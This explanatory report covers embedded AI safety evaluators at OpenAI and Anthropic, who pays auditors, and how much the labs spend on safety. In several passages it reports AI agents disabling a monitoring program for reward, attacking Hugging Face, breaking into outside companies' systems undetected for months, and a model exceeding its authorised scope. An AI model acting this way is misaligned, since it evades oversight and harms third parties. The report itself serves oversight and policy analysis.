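Suppose an engineer at OpenAI wants to tell Apollo about a fault in a recent training run. For three days, agents that switched off a monitoring program received higher scores, and she thinks the model learned from this.

If OpenAI has approved her as a contact, she can explain the fault to an Apollo researcher. If it has not, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before she and the researcher can discuss it properly. OpenAI would then learn that she wanted to talk to an assessor, six weeks after it dismissed three of her colleagues over their handling of sensitive information. She might say nothing, and the finding would be lost before any rule on publication applied.

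If they do talk, Apollo still cannot publish what she said. Its best option is to ask for the records of those three days and look for its own evidence. If the scores and transcripts confirm her account, Apollo can put the finding in its draft report without relying on her word. OpenAI would see the draft and might ask Apollo to remove details of the training task. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and explain how much the missing details matter.

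OpenAI might refuse to hand over the records, saying they would reveal a valuable training method. Apollo would then need an attestation. If OpenAI confirmed in writing that it had rewarded agents for switching off the monitor, Apollo could publish that statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say that it had asked for an attestation and not received one, and that this limited its conclusion about training. Readers would then know there was a gap in the evidence, but not what the engineer had said or whether OpenAI had refused because the claim was wrong, secret or embarrassing.

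Transluce might find the same fault in an old transcript. If OpenAI used the model only internally, Transluce could not publish the result, however strong its evidence. The Safety and Security Committee would read about it, since Transluce gives the committee its complete findings. The committee could press OpenAI to fix the fault, but the public could not know whether it had done so.

This last restriction affects some of the most important models, such as the internal research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

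### Promise and programme compared

Altman's phrase invites a comparison with an ordinary employee who works on safety.

| | What "employee-like" suggests | What the pilots provide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | Access close to that of OpenAI's own safety staff | Some of the same resources, which OpenAI selects for each evaluation |
| Colleagues | Conversations with whoever knows the answer | For Apollo, approved contacts, with others only after it has involved OpenAI |
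| Internal messages | Use of Slack, the company's messaging system | None, according to the critic Sydney Von Arx |
| New lines of inquiry | Some freedom to look into unexpected problems | METR can change direction within one training run; Transluce has to ask for wider access |
| Time | A continuing job | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |

Few people at a large AI company can open every file or read every team's messages, and employees normally cannot publish what they find. The assessors have more freedom to publish, and they also get some unusually sensitive material, including training checkpoints and models' raw chains of thought. But the pilots give them little access to the people who work on a model or to those people's conversations. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR.

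### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers interviews essential because staff can point out what outsiders have overlooked. She makes a similar complaint about Slack. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the tests from which its agents later attacked Hugging Face. An assessor would probably learn more about the reasons for that advice from staff messages sent that day than from training data.

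Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, wrote that embedded auditing will work only if auditors have the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". The Hugging Face inquiry supports his argument, since the investigators' agreed questions did not cover the warnings that OpenAI had missed. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

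Mother Jones objects most strongly to OpenAI's control over the terms, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what assessors examine, or offer each of them a different amount of time and access. The magazine discloses a conflict of interest, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Some variation between the pilots makes sense, since Goodfire needs access to a model's internal workings while Transluce needs records of tests. OpenAI's power to approve individual assessors and staff contacts is harder to justify. OpenAI can reasonably exclude a security risk, but it could also use this power to keep out an unusually critical researcher.

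OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen its work with the assessors over time and to share what it learns so the industry can develop good practices. Ahmad wrote on X that the assessors were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that mattered most.

OpenAI promised employee-like access and then announced something narrower. There are good reasons to start small, since a leak of an unreleased model could be dangerous and OpenAI may want to test its security before it admits more people, but they do not explain why the company promised more. The lack of an agreed industry standard does not explain it either. AEF-1 covers minimum conditions for evaluators, and Apollo's principles and METR's October proposals are only suggestions, but Altman's phrase was itself a rough standard. Anthropic's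 agreement with METR a month earlier showed that a frontier developer could come much closer to it.

The pilots may still lead to deeper access. Transluce's planned follow-up is the most specific sign of this, although Transluce and OpenAI have not finalised the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the whole programme as valuable work with credible partners but insists that it does not fulfil Altman's commitment.

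No findings from the four pilots are known as of early December 2026. Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January, and Apollo's four-month pilot will last until at least mid-March. OpenAI has meanwhile released data on its models' perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to a language model) over time. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent sign, though the data came from OpenAI rather than an assessor.

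### What prompted the pilot

OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six AI and technology companies signed on 29 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI's statement does not go that far. The dates also do not support this explanation of how the programme began, because Altman made his promise 17 days before the signing and OpenAI published its principles a week before it.

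The accord may have made the programme harder to abandon, but it also gave OpenAI an easier commitment to meet. It refers only to "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR, and four outside organisations could satisfy that without anything like an employee's access. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's earlier pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge.

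Altman made the promise in response to Amodei's, and competition with Anthropic was probably the immediate reason. The Hugging Face breach had already damaged trust in OpenAI and made its internal models a public concern. Without the breach, matching Anthropic would have been much less urgent.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same week that it announced the programme, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The lawsuit came too late to have prompted the programme. Transluce's description of its terms is dated 13 November, the Friday before the announcement, so it had already reached an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may have known that a lawsuit was likely, but there is no evidence that this affected the pilots.

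Insiders had some influence, mostly indirect. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei made his pledge, which Altman then matched. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October sent a letter asking it to keep the promise, but the company replied the next day that it was already finalising contracts. Their letter may have discouraged OpenAI from withdrawing, but Korbak's reaction in November shows that they did not get the access they wanted.

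## Accenture's work for Anthropic and the question of who pays the auditor

Six days after Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, the company named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and the two companies also run a joint business selling AI to other firms. METR, by contrast, takes no fees from the developers it assesses. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture started an argument about whether an auditor can judge a company fairly while earning money from it.

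### The agreement of 18 September

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the planned work: evaluating models and trying to make them misbehave, assessing their alignment, and testing their safeguards. Faculty leads the work. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in a deal valued at about \$1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal*. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak to staff. They can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

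Anthropic announced the partnership before settling how it would work, and was still working on its agreement with Faculty in mid-October. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the company. AI Spectrum India reported that Faculty had already done safety work for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unclear whether Faculty counts as new. No findings from Faculty's embedded work are known as of early December 2026.

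ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers and that Anthropic will bring in other evaluators. Reuters found that, to protect trade secrets, the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If such a ban applied to individuals, Accenture could easily staff separate teams, but a small nonprofit would struggle to.

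Anthropic said it was funding the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", but that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Anthropic had proposed the same in June in its Advanced AI Framework. Each company expects to invest at least \$1 billion in the area over five years, but it is not known how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

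### The business the two companies already had

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps large organisations move from AI trials to full use. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude. According to TechInformed, tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Accenture as the tool's largest deployment.

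Accenture is a major customer of Anthropic and also earns money by installing Claude for its clients. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, those clients might delay their projects, and both Accenture and Anthropic would lose income.

The evaluators also share a leader with the rest of Accenture, since Marc Warner is both chief executive of Faculty and chief technology officer of Accenture. He told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. Accenture could protect that trust by keeping the evaluation team's pay and promotion away from managers who sell Claude, but it has not said whether it does. According to NPR, the companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict of interest. Anthropic did not answer NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

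The two companies also compete. In May 2026, Anthropic and three investment firms launched a services company with about \$1.5 billion in committed capital. Fortune (2026) described it as a direct competitor to the largest consulting firms. Accenture might go easy on Anthropic to protect the partnership, or it might have a reason to find fault with a rival. Its staff could also see confidential information about Anthropic during the evaluation.

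### The evaluators' open letter

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI. By October, Reuters counted more than 200 signatories. They wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. AFP quotes three minimum conditions for the evaluating organisation:

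- No frontier developer owns or governs it.
- It has no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers.
- It accepts no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

These conditions allow Anthropic to pay Accenture as long as the amount does not depend on the results. The joint business group is much harder to reconcile with the letter, as Tom's Guide also pointed out. A partnership that trains 30,000 people to work with one company's product would meet most definitions of "significant".

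Financial auditing has a similar rule. Companies still pay their own auditors, but after Enron collapsed, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit.

Such a rule may be needed even for a firm as large as Accenture. Accenture has about 9,000 clients and annual revenue of about \$70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic. But Arthur Andersen was also very large. Enron paid it about \$52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, and roughly half of that was for work other than auditing. The partners who handled the Enron account had much more to lose than the firm as a whole did.

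### The case for choosing Accenture

Anthropic mainly argues that Accenture knows how businesses and governments use AI. Accenture adds that Faculty has tested models for leading AI companies and built an early warning system for Britain's National Health Service during the COVID-19 pandemic. Warner said being part of Accenture lets Faculty do this work at a scale that could influence the whole industry.

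Scale is a strong argument for using Accenture. Faculty had more than 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it, while METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC (2026). A main criticism of METR's arrangement with Anthropic is that six people are too few. Accenture could probably send more. But Faculty also builds AI systems for clients, and neither company has said how many of its staff will evaluate Anthropic's models.

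How much Accenture's experience helps in an audit depends on the danger being examined. People who install AI agents in large companies know how customers get around safeguards and which mistakes do the most damage. That knowledge is less useful for finding out whether a model in training is hiding its aims. METR and Apollo Research have more of a public record on that question. Accenture also gained part of its experience by selling Claude, which gives it a conflict of interest.

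### How other evaluators are paid

| Evaluator | Payment by the developer | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, through Faculty | Anthropic pays directly | Joint business group; large user of Claude Code |
| METR | None | Free model use and access to unreleased models |
| Transluce | None for its OpenAI pilot | OpenAI supplies devices, workspace and computing power |
| SecureBio | Sometimes covers the cost of a test, which SecureBio discloses | Needs the developer's permission to test models before release |
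| Goodfire | Not known for its OpenAI pilot | Uses its own platform inside OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it |

An evaluator that refuses payment is not necessarily free to publish. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, according to Tom's Guide, although METR approved the final text. METR also receives free model use and special access, which it could lose. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

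Transluce separates staff pay from the resources it needs for its work. Computing power supplied for one assessment is of little use to an evaluator afterwards, so it is a weaker incentive than a fee, although OpenAI still decides how much to supply.

Evaluators that sell products have another reason to avoid upsetting developers. Goodfire will use its own platform at OpenAI, as Mother Jones notes, so a successful pilot would also advertise the platform. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire refused to sell itself to OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. But investors in such a firm may still hope to sell it to a frontier developer.

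The same concern arose earlier about companies that sell training data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) discusses Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers and also ranked their models. The paper warns that such evaluations can be biased even when the evaluator acts in good faith. For example, if a company writes both training and test questions, its tests may favour models trained on its style of question.

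Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* describes another way Anthropic has paid outsiders, a 2024 programme to fund third parties that build tests of advanced capabilities. Paying for a test is less risky than paying for an auditor's conclusions, because other researchers can inspect the test and run it themselves.

### METR's donors

Donations to evaluators are growing quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around \$71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of \$13.6 million in 2024, CNBC reports. The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years. METR raised this money before Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to embed evaluators, so those promises cannot explain the increase. For-profit evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which tests models on tasks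 from particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a \$40 million funding round.

CNBC does not name the donors behind the \$71 million. METR received an earlier award of about \$17 million in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a programme that brings philanthropists together to fund large projects. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

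David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP. A ban on money from companies and executives would not necessarily exclude an outside investor with a large stake in Anthropic. METR could answer much of this criticism by publishing a list of its main donors and their holdings in AI companies. METR's work shows little sign of favouritism, since it publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports in May and November.

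### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required certain factories to have an auditor measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

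The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory could not pay more for a good result.
3. Independent technicians returned to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
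4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be very unlikely with honest reporting.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (roughly a fifth of the typical variation in pollution readings). The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

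The researchers introduced the changes together, so the results cannot show exactly how much each one contributed. A central pool might have achieved much less without the repeat measurements.

### What carries over to AI

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. There are only a few frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs \$1 million or more. If five developers each needed two such audits annually, the pool would need at least \$10 million a year, a small amount for companies of this size.

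Random assignment would be harder for AI audits, because there are few experienced evaluators and they specialise. Many auditors in Gujarat could measure the same chimney, but drawing lots between SecureBio and Goodfire for a study of biological weapons would make no sense. An independent body could instead choose among the qualified evaluators and rotate them. This would keep the main benefit of random assignment, which is that the developer can't pick a lenient auditor.

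A second evaluator could check some findings by running the same hacking test on the same checkpoint or rereading a random sample of transcripts. But no instrument can measure whether a model has hidden aims, and two careful teams might disagree about it. Bonuses for accuracy would therefore be risky, since evaluators might report whatever they expected the checkers to say.

The law also required Gujarat's factories to submit audits, and the regulator could punish factories that polluted too much. An AI developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can refuse an auditor it dislikes, so random assignment would do little unless the developer were obliged to accept the assigned auditor.

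The size of the effect probably does not carry over to AI audits either. There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did. METR has described a subtler pressure, and repeating a test would not reveal that an evaluator had left an unflattering claim out of its report. The experiment gives good reason to worry about letting companies choose and pay their auditors, but it does not show how much this distorts reports on AI.

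### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, bring the founding members together and provide the first money. A fund would stop an evaluator from depending on the one company it is judging. But if the association controlled the fund, evaluators would still depend on the industry and might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed several members. The fund would therefore need its own board and contributions that companies could not withdraw after a bad report.

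A government could also license evaluators, as Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in 2025. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could become dependent on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A regulator could revoke a careless evaluator's licence, but Gujarat's auditors also needed official approval, and many still reported false results. Licensing would work better if a public body also chose the evaluator for each audit.

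Philanthropy has already paid for much of the work described so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors can also lose interest, and they decide which dangers receive attention. An evaluator that relies on one or two donors may be as reluctant to disappoint them as a commercial evaluator would be to disappoint a client.

Government evaluators such as Britain's AISI rely on taxpayers, so they don't need donors or fees. But their budgets depend on politics, and a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed also has a conflict of interest. Public bodies also hire from the same small market as AI companies. AI Spectrum India reports that Faculty has worked on safety assessments with AISI as well as with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could advise a government about one of its own clients.

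In the arrangement closest to Gujarat's, developers would pay a compulsory charge into a fund, and a public body would choose the evaluators and have some of their work repeated. That would require legislation and probably take years. Anthropic and Accenture could reduce the conflict of interest sooner by publishing the fee, fixing it for several years, and letting another evaluator check a sample of Accenture's findings.

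### What prompted the choice of Accenture

Anthropic needed an evaluator quickly to show that Amodei's pledge of 12 September was serious, and it cited urgency as its reason for paying Accenture directly. Its existing partnership with Accenture and Faculty's earlier work for Anthropic probably made it easier to reach an agreement quickly. Anthropic has not said whether it considered other firms.

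Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits about pilots that the nonprofits would fund themselves. Choosing Accenture first may have helped politically, because Sacks and others distrusted METR, while governments and large companies were familiar with Accenture. The choice may also have reassured business customers and the investors Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to. Both explanations fit the circumstances, but no published account confirms them.

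Insider criticism probably influenced the pledge, which came days after Jacob Coxon resigned, but there is no sign that employees asked for Accenture. The evaluators' letter appeared on the same day as the agreement, too late to affect the choice of auditor. Anthropic has since given METR, which takes no fee, the broadest access of any evaluator. Anthropic was already in talks with METR when it announced the Accenture deal, so the access was not necessarily a response to the letter.

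## What the labs spend on safety

No frontier developer is known to have published an audited total for its safety spending. Anthropic could have disclosed one in the public prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares, but published accounts of the prospectus mention no such figure. An earlier draft left the figure out, as Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, although about 80 of the draft's 261 main pages dealt with risks.

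The known figures for 2025 and 2026 vary greatly in quality. In the table, "audited" means accountants have checked the accounts behind a figure, as US rules require for the annual accounts in a prospectus. "Stated" means the organisation itself gave the figure.

| Figure | What it covers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| \$12.65 billion | All of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, including \$7.33 billion for computing | Audited |
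| \$8.95 billion | Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, January to June 2026 | Stated; half-year accounts do not need a full audit |
| At least \$1 billion each | What Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest in AI safety over five years | Stated, as an expectation |
| 6% | Safety's share of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026 | Stated |
| \$25 billion | The OpenAI Foundation's commitment to health and "AI resilience" | Stated |
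| About 150 people | Anthropic product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Reported |
| Fewer than 200 people | Specialists in the safety of artificial general intelligence across the industry | Estimated, in a film |

The only audited figure covers everything Anthropic does. Google and Meta publish audited accounts because they are listed companies, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. None of these three companies is known to report AI safety as a separate item.

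### The \$1 billion pledge

Anthropic's \$1 billion comes to \$200 million a year if spread evenly over five years. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported in August that the company's revenue was running at more than \$65 billion a year. \$200 million is about 0.3% of \$65 billion.

The \$65 billion figure projects revenue from a short recent period over a whole year. Anthropic's actual revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 was about \$35 billion, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Revenue also measures what customers pay, so comparing safety spending with costs may reveal more about the company's priorities. The 2025 costs come from The Indian Express' *\$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, and the 2026 costs from its *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

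| Compared with | Amount | \$200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported yearly revenue rate, summer 2026 | \$65 billion | 0.3% |
| Revenue, October 2025 to September 2026 | \$35 billion | 0.6% |
| Computing costs for the first half of 2026, doubled | \$17.9 billion | 1.1% |
| All operating expenses, 2025 | \$12.65 billion | 1.6% |

The answer changes fivefold depending on the denominator, and the \$200 million is uncertain too. Accenture included a legal warning in its press release that such expectations do not guarantee future performance. Descriptions of what the money is for also differ. Accenture's release refers to both "building AI safely" and "AI safety", while CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest \$2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that the investment will support embedded evaluation. The narrower description would cover little besides evaluators and would exclude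 most of Anthropic's own safety research.

The pledge is therefore not Anthropic's total safety spending, and it may not even be an increase.

### Computing power

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures for the week of 13 to 20 July in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That week, 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). For research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12%.

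The 6% is safety work's share of all research computing, and the 12% is its share of the research computing used by agents, but Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* presents them as a range of 6% to 12% for "safety monitoring". If agents used a quarter of all research computing, safety work at 12% of that quarter would account for 3 percentage points of the overall 6%. The other 3 points would come from the remaining three quarters, where safety's share would be only 4%. Large training runs may explain much of the gap, since they use a lot of computing power and Anthropic says safety research usually needs less.

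Anthropic calls the figures conservative. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, explains that when work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. A company trying to inflate its safety total would have chosen a looser rule. But Anthropic picked the week and classified the work itself, and a single week may not be typical.

The 6% also allows a rough check on the \$1 billion pledge. At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic's computing for research and customers would cost \$17.9 billion a year. If research took 19% of that, or about \$3.4 billion, 6% of the research share would be roughly \$200 million, which is what the pledge requires each year for everything it covers. If research took more than 19%, Anthropic was already spending more than the required amount on computing power for safety alone. The split is not public, but 19%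 would be a low share for a company developing several large models at once. Anthropic could therefore probably keep its pledge without spending more than it did in July.

A constant share of computing power may also provide less safety over time. If Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast without faster growth in computing power, as METR found, safety researchers who still get 6% of that power have less of it for each advance in capability.

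OpenAI has published no comparable share. Neither its 2023 pledge nor the 20% that its monitoring adds measures the same thing as Anthropic's 6%.

### Staff, grants and donated shares

The 150 engineers Anthropic reportedly moved would be just under 3% of its staff, which numbered about 5,300 in September 2026. The move takes them off product work, but it can be temporary, and customers also pay for reliability and privacy. No frontier developer is known to publish a count of its safety staff that is defined clearly enough to compare from year to year. The film's estimate of fewer than 200 specialists, which Tom's Guide repeated, has no published method and is too weak to support a trend.

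Grants are also hard to count as safety spending. The OpenAI Foundation announced its \$25 billion commitment in October 2025 without dividing the money between medical research and AI resilience, so the amount for AI safety is unclear. Anthropic's prospectus mentions a \$200 million commitment to work with governments on the economic and social effects of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That work may be valuable, but it doesn't address safety risks such as an AI agent escaping a test.

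Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic has issued 846,840,960 shares to a public benefit subsidiary that it owns. At the \$74 a share assumed in the prospectus, they would be worth about \$63 billion, more than 60 times the five-year pledge. They would become safety spending only if the subsidiary sold shares and used the proceeds for safety, and the subsidiary has not publicly committed any known amount to that.

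### What the pauses cost

Companies can also give up time and revenue for safety. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped planned work.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks, as announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From late September, with no known end date |
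| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with no new date known |
| Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training for a new model | More than a month |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would end the September pause only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra is less direct. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

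Neither company has said what any of this costs. Idle chips probably cost little, since a company can use them for other research or to serve customers. Delayed revenue matters more. According to thezvi, Anthropic's revenue reached \$16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, or about 13% a month. If a delay had set all of that growth back by one month, revenue for the quarter would have been about \$14.8 billion, a loss of \$2 billion. That assumption is extreme, because customers would have kept buying more of the existing models, but even a tenth of the loss would equal one year of the \$1 billion pledge.

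The companies also had commercial reasons for these delays. Anthropic postponed its new model to improve protection against theft, which also guards its trade secrets. A model that exceeds its authority, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, would be hard to sell to a bank. Shelving Astra may have set OpenAI back only briefly, since Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to a version 6.2 in the autumn.

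Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given his own list of sacrifices, including the delay of the Mythos model and strict filters on biological questions, which can turn away legitimate scientists as well as dangerous users. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, agrees that these measures were costly but thinks Anthropic had to take several of them for other reasons.

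Enforcing its own rules could cost Anthropic more than the pledge. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its \$33 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or \$1.7 billion to \$2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them. Some of the violations are probably commercial, such as competitors training models on Claude's answers, so only part of this revenue concerns safety.

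### The AI Safety Index

Independent ratings compare what companies do about safety, although they do not measure spending. The best known is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit whose president, Max Tegmark, argues that voluntary promises are not enough. For the edition of 7 July 2026, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. They used public information and the companies' answers to a survey, and judged six areas:

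- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

민 (2026), in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, gives these overall grades:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | F |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |

No company received an A in any area, and the reviewers judged all nine companies' efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate". FLI also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping the "red lines" at which they had said they would stop development.

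The grades partly reflect how much a company discloses. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had less evidence of anything those companies did well. The index also covers more than the technical safety of models. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, but the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements" (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). The July edition appeared before the Hugging Face breach and the promises that followed, so it can serve only as a baseline for judging those promises.

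### Criticism, incidents or customers

It is unclear whether safety spending rose in 2026 as a share of the companies' total spending. Insider criticism is only one possible explanation for the new pledges and pauses.

The timing is consistent with criticism having prompted the pledge and the disclosure. Anthropic published its computing figures five days after Amodei's essay and announced the \$1 billion a day later, within about two weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation. But the critics had not mainly asked for money. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter made a request to the US government that did not involve the companies' budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies in the week it appeared, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. Criticism probably influenced Anthropic's decision to publish its figures more than the figures themselves.

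Incidents explain the pauses much better. OpenAI stopped training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and stopped again after further incidents in September. Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests after four of its models got into outside companies' systems during such exercises. Soon after learning of the incidents, each company stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong. Sam Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally".

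Commercial need is a third explanation, and it would explain spending on reliability and security even if nobody had resigned. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Failures are also expensive. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to withdraw or retrain models already in use "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia told companies not to release products they were not confident in, and ITPro quotes him applying this to functionality as well as safety.

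But customers also give labs reasons to spend less on safety. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue, that frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier", and that safety competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff. It released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. Commercial need therefore does little to explain safety work that customers never see, such as studying whether a model in training hides its aims. A rise in spending on such work would be better evidence that critics or incidents had changed the company's priorities.

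### Whether results matter more than budgets

A company could reply that the public should judge its results rather than its spending. A large budget can pay for useless research, and one cheap change to a test environment might prevent a disaster. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people.

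In August, Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' records afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise computer systems fell more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the ordinary ChatGPT setup.

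These numbers are harder to interpret than a budget. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Transformer reports that intrusions into other companies' systems during internal tests had gone unnoticed for months. A count of known incidents would have looked reassuring during that time. Results are a good guide to frequent, detectable failures, but for rare catastrophes there may be no results to measure until it is too late, so the public has to look at the labs' effort as well.

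### What would show a rise

Readers would need to know the amount a company spends on safety as well as the percentage, even if it published the percentage every year. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power for research and gives 6 to safety, then uses 300 the next year and gives 12. Its computing power for safety has doubled, but the share has fallen from 6% to 4%. Someone who saw only the share would think safety had been cut, while the amount alone would not show that total research had grown faster.

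To show a real rise, a developer would have to disclose:

- its safety spending in dollars, computing power and full-time staff, both as totals and as shares, for whole years that include at least one before September 2026
- a fixed definition of safety, with separate lines for alignment research, testing, monitoring, security and product reliability
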